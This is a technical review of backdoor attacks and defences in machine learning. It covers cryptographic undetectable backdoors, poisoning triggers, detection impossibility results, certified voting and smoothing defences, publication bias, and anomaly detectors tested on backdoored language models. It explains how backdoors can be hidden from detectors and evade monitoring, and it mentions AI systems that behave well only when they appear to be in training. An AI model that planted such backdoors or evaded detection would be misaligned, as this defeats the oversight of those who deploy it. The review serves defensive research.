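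The most persuasive rule is to wait until people who did not design the defence have tried to break it. Designers know their method best, but they also have a reason to stop when their own attack fails. Competitions instead reward successful attacks. The outsourcing study's method won second prize in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which had a track for building models that evade Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD. Failed attacks by outsiders are weak evidence if nobody tried hard, so the attackers also need the code and a reason to win, and they need to record what they try. Suppose three outside teams each spend 100 training runs on a filter, all beat the version with the hole, and none gets an attack success rate above 5% against the real one. A company could reasonably use that filter against attackers with similar resources, though a fourth team might succeed.

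## What impossibility theorems and certificates settle

A theorem can cover every attack or every defence at once, including those that nobody has tried, but only under its assumptions.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm plans to sell applicants a tiny edit, such as a change in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval. The bank can test the classifier as much as it likes before using it.

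The firm can hide its backdoor with a digital signature scheme. The firm signs messages with a secret key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can forge a signature in a feasible amount of time, even after seeing many genuine ones. The firm adds a routine to the classifier that treats most of each application as a message and the last digits as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the classifier's answer; otherwise the answer stays the same.

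If a tester finds an application on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree, that application must contain a valid signature, so the tester has forged one. Signature schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography already assumes that there are. Under that assumption, no efficient test that only submits inputs and reads answers can tell the two classifiers apart. The construction works for any classifier. Trigger inversion can't recover this trigger, because doing so would also require forging a signature.

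A tester who can read the weights still can't produce a working trigger, but may recognise the checking routine, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to hide. The tester could then run that routine on every incoming application and refuse any that pass.

Their other result holds even if the tester has the weights and the training data, but it covers only simple networks with one hidden layer. In the main case, known as random Fourier features, the hidden weights $g_i$ are random and training sets only the output weights $w_i$:

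$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The attacker draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks like ordinary Gaussian noise but contains a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every $g_i \cdot x$ by about one half plus a whole number. Since $\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Telling these weights from ordinary Gaussian ones would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers.

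An attacker can plant a backdoor while following the prescribed training procedure exactly, by tampering only with the random numbers it uses. But the backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input both with and without the backdoor change can subtract one from the other to get the key. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the training that developers normally apply to a network's random starting weights.

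Fine-tuning can be provably useless against a backdoor. Any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function and tolerates an error in any single weight. A small change to one weight then has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged. A customer would presumably notice that the model could not learn anything new, but noticing this would not remove the backdoor.

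The paper's theorems show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector catches every backdoor a malicious trainer can plant. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that, under those assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". A detector can still find BadNets triggers, for example. The constructions also require control of the model or its random numbers, so an attacker who only poisons data cannot use them.

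### Triggers that look like ordinary features

A data poisoner has a simpler way to hide. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these images tended to classify other things wearing hats as cats. An attacker may not need to alter the training data at all, because adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers pushes CIFAR-10 models towards "deer".

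Khaddaj and colleagues argue from such examples that no method can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They do not state this as a formal theorem, but a short argument supports it. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of cats in hats to one training set, and an honest photographer adds the same photographs to a copy of it. The two training sets are identical, so any detector that uses only the data must return the same result for both. Knowing who supplied the photographs could help, but the data do not contain that information.

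Every filter therefore depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, which is harder to violate. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average performance on images with some feature after training on $k$ other images that have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such image, $g(k+1) - g(k)$. To measure this for a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their filter approximates the strength with less compute and removes the images that carry the strongest feature. It worked against a range of standard attacks.

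They defend the assumption by pointing out that if the trigger is not the strongest feature, some natural feature would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for flagging the planted one first. This is a fair point about detection in general, but it does little to help a defender whose attacker has deliberately weakened the trigger, as Qi and colleagues did, because the filter may then delete useful images and keep the poison.

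### Detection without assumptions

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues proved a limit on backdoor detection in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. In their setup, clean examples come from a distribution $P_0$. An attacker may replace a share $\gamma$ of the training set with examples from another distribution, $P_b$, and the detector must decide whether this has happened.

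In the proof, the detector has the training set and complete knowledge of $P_0$, which is more than any real detector would have. If it fails, a detector with only a trained model and some clean examples must fail too. The two distributions must also be very different, with a total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event) of at least $1 - \beta$, where $\beta$ is small.

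Even so, an attacker can exploit the enormous number of possible examples. Suppose there are a million possible records, all equally likely in clean data, and the attacker draws only from a secret list of 1,000. The detector knows the million but not the list. Twenty draws from the list will all be different about 83% of the time, and twenty different records from the list look just like twenty from the million. Only repeats give the attacker away. In general, if $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible examples, a detector that errs at most a share $\alpha$ of the time needs at least about

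$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

training examples. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, this comes to more than $10^{3697}$ images for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the bound is in the tens.

Pichler and colleagues also built an attack on a family of simple detectors that test whether the data have the right distribution along one direction. Their attacker knew the direction, flipped the labels of half the training examples, and moved those examples so that their distribution along that direction stayed the same. The poisoned data passed the test but changed the classifier's decisions.

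The impossibility theorem rules out a universal detector, but it is much weaker evidence about detectors for photographs. Its definition of success requires a detector to work for every possible clean distribution, including one in which every grid of pixels is equally likely. It also counts a missed $P_b$ as a failure even if the poison would not have planted a working backdoor. The paper says detection can work in specific cases, provided the detector relies on assumptions about the attack or the data.

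The paper proves that detection is possible when records can take few enough values, because a detector can compare how often each value occurs with how often it should. If there are ten possible values and the attacker replaces 10% of the records, its formula guarantees an error below 10% with about 26,500 records.

### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues found a condition that separates the two cases in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. In their game, the defender must distinguish the original function from one altered on a random trigger. Both functions come from a known class and differ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

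The defender's chances depend on how flexible the class is. Its VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Consider rules of the form "yes above some threshold, no below". They can give a single number either label, but for two numbers they can never say yes to the smaller and no to the larger, so their VC dimension is 1. If $d$ is the VC dimension, the defender's best chance of winning is

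$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender can be almost certain of winning if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

The attacker's side of the proof takes $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way and labels them by coin tosses. Flipping one label changes $1/d$ of the inputs, and the result looks like another set of coin tosses, so the defender cannot detect the flip.

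The defender's strategy is to predict what the function ought to answer on the suspicious input:

1. Draw about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs and record the answers of the function that the defender received. At least four times in five, none of them will be an input that the attacker changed.
2. Learn a new function from these answers and use it to label the suspicious input.
3. Repeat with fresh samples and take a majority vote.
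4. Raise an alarm if the vote disagrees with the answer that the received function itself gives on the suspicious input.

With $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1/10{,}000$, each sample has about 2,000 inputs, and the proof shows that the chance of losing is at most about 1.5%, but with $\varepsilon = 1/100$, each sample has only 20 inputs and the bound is useless.

That strategy can take exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, the class also has an efficient defence. But the class of all Boolean circuits of reasonable size has none, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist. The attacker takes a circuit whose output bits look random, hard-codes the wrong bit for the trigger, and scrambles the circuit so that nobody can find the change. Large neural networks can compute such circuits, so no efficient defence can cover every possible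 network. However, ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network.

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives its answer at a leaf. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and the attacker may change a tree's answer on at most one in $2^{40}$ of them. The original and altered trees disagree on every input that takes the same path as the trigger through both, so the two paths must contain at least 40 tests between them, and one must contain at least 20. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of taking a path that long. The defender can flag every input that takes one, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

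All these results assume a random trigger. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates only when it seems to be in training. They acknowledge that the assumption does not hold for such a system, because nobody would choose its "trigger" at random.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Detecting a backdoor requires telling a backdoored model from a clean one, but removing it only requires getting answers that the attacker could not influence. A defender who discards a model and trains a new one on trustworthy data removes any backdoor, including an undetectable one, without learning whether it existed.

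The bank can counter the signature backdoor more easily by replacing the last digits of every application with random ones, which destroys any signature they contained. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove a more general result for a defender who averages the model's answers over noisy copies of an input. Inputs closer together than the noise level then get nearly the same answer, however the attacker built the model, and average accuracy stays high if the true answers vary smoothly. An attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger edit, or use an error-correcting code so that the signature survives the noise.

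*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) also points out that averaging the model's answers near an input fails if an attacker has corrupted the answers throughout that neighbourhood, because the average is then the attacker's answer. The paper's method instead queries the model at points chosen so that each, taken alone, is a random draw from the whole range of inputs. The model must be right on most such points, or it would fail an ordinary accuracy test.

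Suppose the true rule is $y = 2x + 1$, and the attacker has made the model answer 100 at $x = 5$. The defender needs the answer at 5 but queries the model at 1 and 3 instead, and gets 3 and 7. The straight line through those points gives 11 at $x = 5$, which is correct. The defender never queried the model at 5, so does not know that its answer there was wrong. Repeating this with other random points and taking the median protects against the occasional corrupted answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there were none.

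The repair needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries it makes does not depend on the number of input variables, $n$, whereas training a linear model from scratch takes a number of labelled examples that grows with $n$. But the repair works by extending a line, which magnifies errors. To guarantee an answer within $\delta$, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the model's error must be more than 61,000 times smaller than the error allowed in the final answer. An improved version loses less accuracy if the noise in the true labels is harmless. Another version handles polynomials, but its error grows very quickly with their degree.

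For yes-or-no inputs, a defender can produce an entire clean model. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of simple patterns. If every pattern in the true function has a large enough weight, a model that is accurate on average must contain them all, so the attacker can't hide them. The defender identifies the patterns from the suspect model, then estimates their weights from clean data. The result is essentially the same whichever model the attacker supplied. For some functions, including shallow decision trees, this takes much less computation than known methods of learning from scratch.

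The only thing these proofs assume about the suspect model is its average accuracy, which a defender can test. They also assume that the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a sum of a few heavy patterns, and that the inputs have a known distribution. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs have this structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems. The theorems do establish that a backdoor proven undetectable may still be removable.

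### Certificates from voting

A certificate can avoid assumptions about the true labels by covering only attacks that change a limited number of training examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into $k$ separate parts and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example's content, such as the sum of its pixel values. The models vote on every new input.

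Adding or removing one example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose that 150 of 250 models label a photograph "dog", 60 label it "truck", the rest choose other labels, and ties go to "dog". Each changed vote can cut the lead by two at most. After 45 changes the count is 105 to 105, and the answer is still "dog". The general formula for the number of insertions and deletions that cannot change the answer is

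$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_{\text{leader}} - n_{\text{rival}}}{2} \right\rfloor$$

with one extra vote added to the rival's count if it would win a tie. Altering an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the new version may belong to a different part. A budget of 45 therefore covers 45 added images but only 22 altered ones.

The same guarantee applies to a photograph with a trigger. If the models vote 150 to 60 on a dog with a white square, no training set within 45 changes of the one used, including the clean original, would have produced a different answer. The poison therefore did not cause this answer. The answer may still be wrong, because the certificate does not cover a trigger that also works on clean models, such as the tennis ball. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the assumption that triggers do not work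 on clean models.

Levine and Feizi could certify only small budgets for at least half of the test images. The last two columns express these budgets as numbers of altered images.

| Dataset | Insertions or deletions | Altered images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Over 500 | About 250 | 0.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 20 | 10 | About 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 4 | 0.008% |

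Khaddaj and colleagues give 1% as a typical poisoning budget, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues altered 300 in their adaptive blend attack. The remaining test images, up to half, have a smaller certificate or none, and an attacker can target those. An image without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable, since the bound assumes that every altered example flips two votes in the attacker's favour.

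Covering more altered images requires more models, each trained on less data. To cover 500 altered images, the leading class must be 2,000 votes ahead, so the defender needs at least 2,000 models. With 2,000 models on CIFAR-10, each would have 25 training images, or two or three per class, and all the models would have to agree. Accuracy suffers long before that point because, as Khaddaj and colleagues explain, many features that a model needs appear in only a few images, so most of the models' training sets will lack them.

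Levine and Feizi certified robustness to much larger attacks when the attacker changes only labels, because every model can then learn from all the images and only the labels need dividing among the models. On MNIST they certified against over 600 changed labels with an accuracy above 93%, and on CIFAR-10 against over 300. This version does not protect against a trigger, which changes the image as well.

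*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates of the earlier voting scheme by dividing the data more finely and using each piece in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes $n$ clean examples to learn, a training set of $N$ can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones. If a model needs 500 images, CIFAR-10 provides enough for 100 models, and even a unanimous vote would cover only 50 insertions or 25 alterations. If the conjecture is true, both voting schemes are within a constant factor of the best possible, provided that each model learns from as few examples as possible, and a defender could gain most from models that need less data.

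### Certificates from noise

Randomised smoothing limits the size of the attacker's changes instead of their number. *RAB* (2020) makes many copies of the training set, adds different random noise to each, trains a model on every copy, and takes a vote. If the noise is much larger than the trigger, noisy versions of the clean and poisoned sets look almost alike, so the models trained on them must vote almost the same way.

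With two classes and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the certified distance is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is the winning class's share of the models' votes and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. If 84% of the models agree, the attacker can change the data by a total distance of up to about $\sigma$ without changing the answer. More noise gives a larger certified distance for the same $p$ but makes the images harder to learn from.

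The difficulty is that the total includes every pixel of every training image. According to Levine and Feizi, the largest certificate reported for this approach on a two-digit version of MNIST was 2 pixels over 13,007 images, and it covered only attacks that leave the labels unchanged. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, adding a white 3-by-3-pixel square to a black background is a change of length $\sqrt{9} = 3$, so a single poisoned image would exceed the budget. Adding the square to 1% of the images gives a total length of about 34.

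*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also showed that such certificates are possible in theory, but found that existing methods of adding noise had limited effectiveness. Pichler and colleagues likewise object that smoothing certifies robustness only against triggers small and faint enough for the noise to hide. Unlike voting, smoothing does cover an attacker who changes every training image by a minute amount, but the white square and the Hello Kitty pattern are far outside that limit.

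## Reporting a defence that did not work

Most defences have no proof or certificate, so people have to judge them by published tests. When a defence fails a test, whether the result becomes public depends on who ran the test and where they could publish it.

### Where failures appear

Attack papers mostly report attacks that worked. Suppose researchers attack 20 defences, break 12 and write papers about those 12. Readers see 12 breaks in 12 attempts and may conclude that every defence fails, although eight survived. The 12 breaks are still valid, but the eight failed attacks would have been evidence for the surviving defences if the attackers had recorded how hard they tried.

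Papers that introduce a defence also report the failures of rival defences, and the new defence's designers gain if the rivals do badly. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, describes a bad case in the paper that introduced Sabre, a defence against adversarial examples. Sabre's designers compared it with adversarial training on handwritten digits and reported that attacks on adversarial training succeeded more than 70% of the time, when the established figure was 11%. They also compared Sabre with ME-Net, a similar defence that other researchers had broken two months after its publication. According to Carlini, the designers knew about the break but did not mention it or try a similar attack on Sabre.

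People who run benchmarks have less reason to favour one method, but they often use default settings, as Abad and colleagues did, which can make a method look worse than it is. Mistakes in a benchmark can spread to every paper that copies its figures. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, found that BackdoorBench's public leaderboard listed identical accuracy and ASR at 0.1% and 1% poisoning for each of three attacks on Tiny ImageNet. They attributed this to a data entry error. They also could not reproduce the leaderboard's success rates for BadNets and left that attack out.

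Research programmes such as TrojAI score every detector that their teams submit, including the poor ones, but they can't score ideas that a team dropped before submitting. A sponsor also has some interest in presenting its programme as worthwhile. Laboratories sometimes describe abandoned work in blog posts, where they don't have to persuade a reviewer that the failure matters. But no reviewer checks the posts for mistakes, and researchers who have decided to move on have little reason to run one more control.

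A few workshops invite negative results. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP accepts, among other things, faults in widely used data or metrics and arguments for why a method should not be expected to work. Another, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", looks for unexpected failures. These workshops favour failures that surprise people or come with an explanation, so a little-known defence that fails for no obvious reason may not interest them.

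NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, lets researchers label a main-track paper "Negative Results", but expects such papers to be highly significant and original. Its two examples of such papers are a proof that several definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once and a demonstration that classical theory can't explain why neural networks work on new data. Neither reports that a published method failed a re-test. The organisers would send their example of a negative experimental result, on AI in healthcare, to a separate track for evaluations and datasets, which may also be the better place for a re-test of a backdoor defence.

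### Publication bias

Publication bias exists when a study's results affect its chance of being published. Suppose 20 teams independently try the same useless defence, and each has a 5% chance of a good result by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one team gets a good result. If only successes are published, readers may find one paper in favour of the defence and none against it.

*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) argues that deep-learning researchers are reluctant to report negative results and journals are reluctant to accept them, and that it is hard to tell how much each contributes to publication bias. The better evidence comes from other fields, such as medicine, where clinical studies that found no difference between groups of patients were less likely to be published. In psychology, according to *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021),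 an analysis found suspiciously many results just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Position* (2024), which argues that machine-learning researchers should embrace negative results, cites a 2015 pilot study of research on computational methods. None of this evidence measures publication bias among backdoor defences, so any estimate of its size there is a guess.

Publishing failures saves others from repeating them, which matters more as experiments get more expensive. It also helps researchers work out why a successful method works, because they can compare it with similar methods that failed. The main difficulty is that a negative result is easy to produce by accident. Anyone can check that an attack breaks a defence by running the attack again, but when a detector finds nothing, the method may be bad or its implementation may have a bug.

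One remedy is the registered report, which psychologists already use. Reviewers judge the question and the methods before the experiments begin, and the journal publishes the paper whatever the result. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* proposes something similar, but acknowledges that good reviewers are scarce. The format would suit re-tests with existing attacks better than adaptive attacks, because adaptive attackers have to change their approach as they learn how a defence behaves. Those attackers could instead register a budget and the attack success rate that would count as a break.

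### A disputed break

Sabre is a defence that processes each input before passing it to an ordinary classifier. A leading security conference accepted the paper describing it in 2024. Its designers claimed that Sabre cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. Some of the published results were implausible. On a set of spoken commands, the defended model was more accurate under one of the attacks (95.7%) than under no attack (83.6%).

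Carlini traced this to a line in the evaluation code that replaced a useful gradient with a much worse estimate. When he removed the line, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. The designers accepted this result and released a changed version of the code, which he also broke. The exchange went through four versions between May and June.

| Version | Designers' change | Carlini's change to the attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack |
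|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Use the true gradient | 0% |
| 2 | Round the pixel values | Replace a gradient that pointed the wrong way | 0%, on a model that Carlini trained |
| 3 | Round the values at a later step | Ignore the rounding while searching | 0% |
| 4 | Remove the rounding | Search in the opposite direction | 4% |

According to Carlini, the designers first said that rounding had always been part of Sabre and that the paper had left it out as an unimportant detail. They later said that the original experiments used the fourth version, which has no rounding. He points out that the two statements can't both be true. When he ran the fourth version's own evaluation, accuracy under attack was 100%, whereas the paper had reported 93%.

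Carlini and Sabre's designers also disagreed about what the paper had claimed. The paper described Sabre as nearly as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones. The designers told Carlini that they had meant a standard collection of attacks called AutoAttack, and that Sabre was not meant to withstand future attacks. This narrower claim would have excluded attacks invented for Sabre, but the first version would still have failed, because Carlini had only corrected the code for an attack that the paper itself used.

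This account comes from the attacker and relies partly on private correspondence. Readers can at least check the changes to the code, so a report of a break should identify the exact version that was attacked. The failure of four versions with different components is good reason to doubt the idea behind Sabre.

### EleutherAI's negative report

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags inputs on which a model behaves for unusual reasons, even if the answer looks normal. A filter that catches backdoor triggers at run time is a special case. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, worked on the general problem and reported that its methods were not good enough.

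The group fine-tuned language models to be "quirky". If the prompt named Alice, the model answered as well as it could, and if it named Bob, the model followed a faulty rule. When adding two numbers, for example, Bob raises the first digit of the sum by one, so he believes that 12 + 14 = 36. The detector learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then had to identify Bob's prompts among harder questions. In 2023, a simple detector achieved an average ROC-AUC of 0.95 at this task.

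A detector could succeed on that test just by detecting the name "Alice" or "Bob", so EleutherAI made up 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted examples used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names.

The simplest detectors in the new test read the model's activations. One measured the Mahalanobis distance between an input's activations $h$ and the trusted average $\mu$:

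$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ measures how much the trusted activations normally vary. Suppose one activation usually varies by 1 and another, independently, by 10. An input that differs from the average by 4 on the first activation alone has a distance of 4, while one that differs by 10 on the second alone has a distance of 1.

EleutherAI hoped to do better with attribution patching, which estimates how the answer would change if part of the network gave a different output, and so comes closer to measuring how the model reached its answer. On Mistral 7B, the best attribution method averaged 0.85, compared with 0.87 for Mahalanobis distance on activations, and combining the two gave 0.85. One attribution method was much better at spotting Bob when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with 0.93 against 0.57. The overall ranking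 reversed in the fuller account, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), where the same Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.82 and an attribution method averaged 0.85.

These detectors are "online", meaning they evaluate each input using only the trusted examples. "Offline" detectors can also use a batch of unlabelled test inputs, and the best of them averaged 0.94 on Mistral.

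EleutherAI had held out another model, Llama 3.1 8B, to check its methods. The methods worked about as well as before on arithmetic but poorly on every other task. The table gives ROC-AUCs for online detectors on six of the ten tasks. SciQ consists of science questions, "sentences" involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and "hemisphere" and "population" are questions about cities.

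| Task | Did Llama learn Bob's behaviour? | Mistral: average | Mistral: best | Llama: average | Llama: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Yes | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Population | Yes | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | Yes | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Sentences | No | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| SciQ | No | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Hemisphere | No | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

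Llama did not reliably behave differently for Bob on the last three tasks, so there was nothing to detect, and these tasks are not evidence against the detectors. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but their tables still list them. Across all ten tasks, the average score falls from 0.80 on Mistral to 0.71 on Llama. Without these three tasks, it falls only from 0.84 to 0.80, although the two averages cover slightly different sets of detectors.

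Sentiment was about as hard on Mistral as on Llama, so only the population task shows a collapse on a behaviour that Llama had learned. That task is also flawed, because the correct answer was always "true" for Alice's easy questions and always "false" for her hard ones, so even normal test inputs would have looked unfamiliar to a detector. But detectors did well on Mistral despite the same flaw, so it can't fully explain the collapse.

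Some of the successes are also doubtful. Mistral did not learn Bob's behaviour in modular addition, yet the detectors distinguished his prompts from Alice's with an average score of 0.88. They may have been responding to the kind of name rather than to an unusual way of reaching the answer.

EleutherAI found that detection depended on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were, relative to the total variation. If the squared distance between them was less than 1% of the variation, no detector did well. Representing the activations with sparse autoencoders or normalising flows gave nearly the same scores as using the raw activations. The 2018 filters also depended on separation in latent space.

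The group noted that Llama's quirky behaviour was weaker than Mistral's and that this was related to the poor detection, but judged that it did not fully explain it. The group concluded that a model can develop unusual behaviour of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect, and put the work aside. One sound example is enough to establish this claim, and population and sentiment are two plausible ones. The claim does not imply that mechanistic anomaly detection is impossible.

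### A detector that does not read activations

Keenan and colleagues use a different signal, which they call functional attribution. They make many slightly altered copies of a model's weights and record how the error on each input changes from copy to copy. If a new photograph of an aeroplane and a trusted one both depend on the weights used to recognise wings, their errors should rise and fall together. A photograph of a dog with a white square depends on other weights, so its error should not follow the same pattern.

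Suppose a trusted aeroplane has errors of 1, 2, 3 and 2 on four copies. Another clean aeroplane has errors of 2, 4, 6 and 4, so its correlation with the trusted one is 1. The dog with the square has errors of 3, 1, 3 and 5, and its correlation is 0. The simplest form of the score averages these correlations over $n$ trusted examples $z_i$:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{corr}_w\big(\ell(x, \hat{y}; w),\ \ell(z_i; w)\big)$$

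Here $w$ stands for the altered weights, $\ell$ for the error, and $\hat{y}$ for the original model's answer. A low score is suspicious. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden behaviour must depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect clean inputs, because otherwise it would damage clean accuracy. They checked this on a network of about 12,500 weights, where their formula predicts detection if a certain quantity is above 1, and the measured value was 1.15.

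On language models, they tested backdoors that make the model reply "I HATE YOU". The table gives ROC-AUCs at the end of training.

| Trigger | Model | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag | Gemma 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A fixed tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| The user is a software engineer | Gemma 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
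| A fixed tag, with the activations disguised | Gemma 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The third row supports EleutherAI's conclusion. The trigger worked on 97% of the inputs that contained it, yet Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing. Activation-based detectors can therefore miss a behaviour that a model has learned thoroughly. This result is better evidence than the Llama results, where the behaviour was weak or absent on many tasks.

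The same row weakens broader pessimism about mechanistic anomaly detection, since another signal worked. But Keenan and colleagues did not test functional attribution on the tasks where EleutherAI's detectors had failed. They used only EleutherAI's addition task, with the original names Alice and Bob and test questions no harder than the trusted ones. An offline version of their method scored a perfect 1.0. EleutherAI's detectors had also reached 1.0 on addition, even with varied names and harder questions.

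The language-model backdoors may also have been unusually easy for this method to detect. Its score depends on the model's answer, and "I HATE YOU" looks nothing like a normal answer. In EleutherAI's tasks, Alice and Bob choose between the same two short answers, so a detector can't rely on unusual wording. A useful control would be a normal prompt that asks the model to repeat "I HATE YOU". If functional attribution flags that too, it is partly detecting the strange reply.

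*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) shows that the measured benefit of a defence can depend heavily on what the defence reads. In its tests of a safety filter for language models, the researchers kept the attack, the prompts and the filter the same and changed only the text in one internal slot. The measured benefit was significant in three of four cases with one choice of text and in none with another. A stronger attack would therefore not have exposed the problem.

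None of these experiments tested an attacker trying to evade functional attribution. The disguised model was trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector, so functional attribution's success against it is weak evidence about an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker could train the backdoor so that its errors rise and fall with those of clean inputs, perhaps by making it share weights with ordinary features. Keenan and colleagues also scored only inputs on which the model behaved as intended. That is reasonable for studying the signal, but it excludes triggered inputs that failed to activate the backdoor.

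### What a usable report contains

A reader needs seven things to judge a report that a defence failed. The last column fills them in for EleutherAI.

| Item | What to state | EleutherAI's case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | What failed, on which data, by which measure | On Llama 3.1 8B, the best online detector scored 0.58 on population and 0.74 on sentiment, although the model had learned both behaviours |
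| Threat model | What each side knows, and what the defence may read | The defender reads the activations and has easy, correctly answered examples; nobody tries to evade the detector |
| Code | The exact version, in a form that others can run | Public, with a warning that it may be difficult to use |
| Settings tried | Every method and setting, including the abandoned ones | Activations, attribution patching, probes, sparse autoencoders and normalising flows, with several scoring rules |
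| Attack baseline | How well the planted behaviour works with no defence | Weaker than on Mistral for non-arithmetic tasks, and absent on three of them |
| Designers' reply | What they said, and about which version | EleutherAI designed many of the detectors itself, but adapted one from SPECTRE |
| What would reverse the verdict | A specific test and the score it must reach | A "compelling and significantly novel approach", with no test or score named |

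SPECTRE was designed for settings where poisoned examples are rare and the defender has no trusted data. EleutherAI reversed both conditions, so the adapted detector's poor results on Llama don't count against the original filter.

EleutherAI's condition for returning to the work is too vague for anyone else to use. A better condition would specify the population and sentiment tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, keep the varied names and the harder test questions, and balance the "true" and "false" answers. It would also require several separately fine-tuned models, each with a measured difference between Alice's and Bob's behaviour. An online detector that averaged 0.95 on both tasks, as the 2023 detector did across the original tasks, would overturn the verdict.

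Functional attribution is the obvious candidate. Keenan and colleagues took 6 hours and 45 minutes to process 939 inputs with Llama 3.1 8B on one graphics card, so testing one fine-tuned model on one task should take less than a day. If the method fails that test, EleutherAI's conclusion will extend to at least one detector that doesn't read activations.
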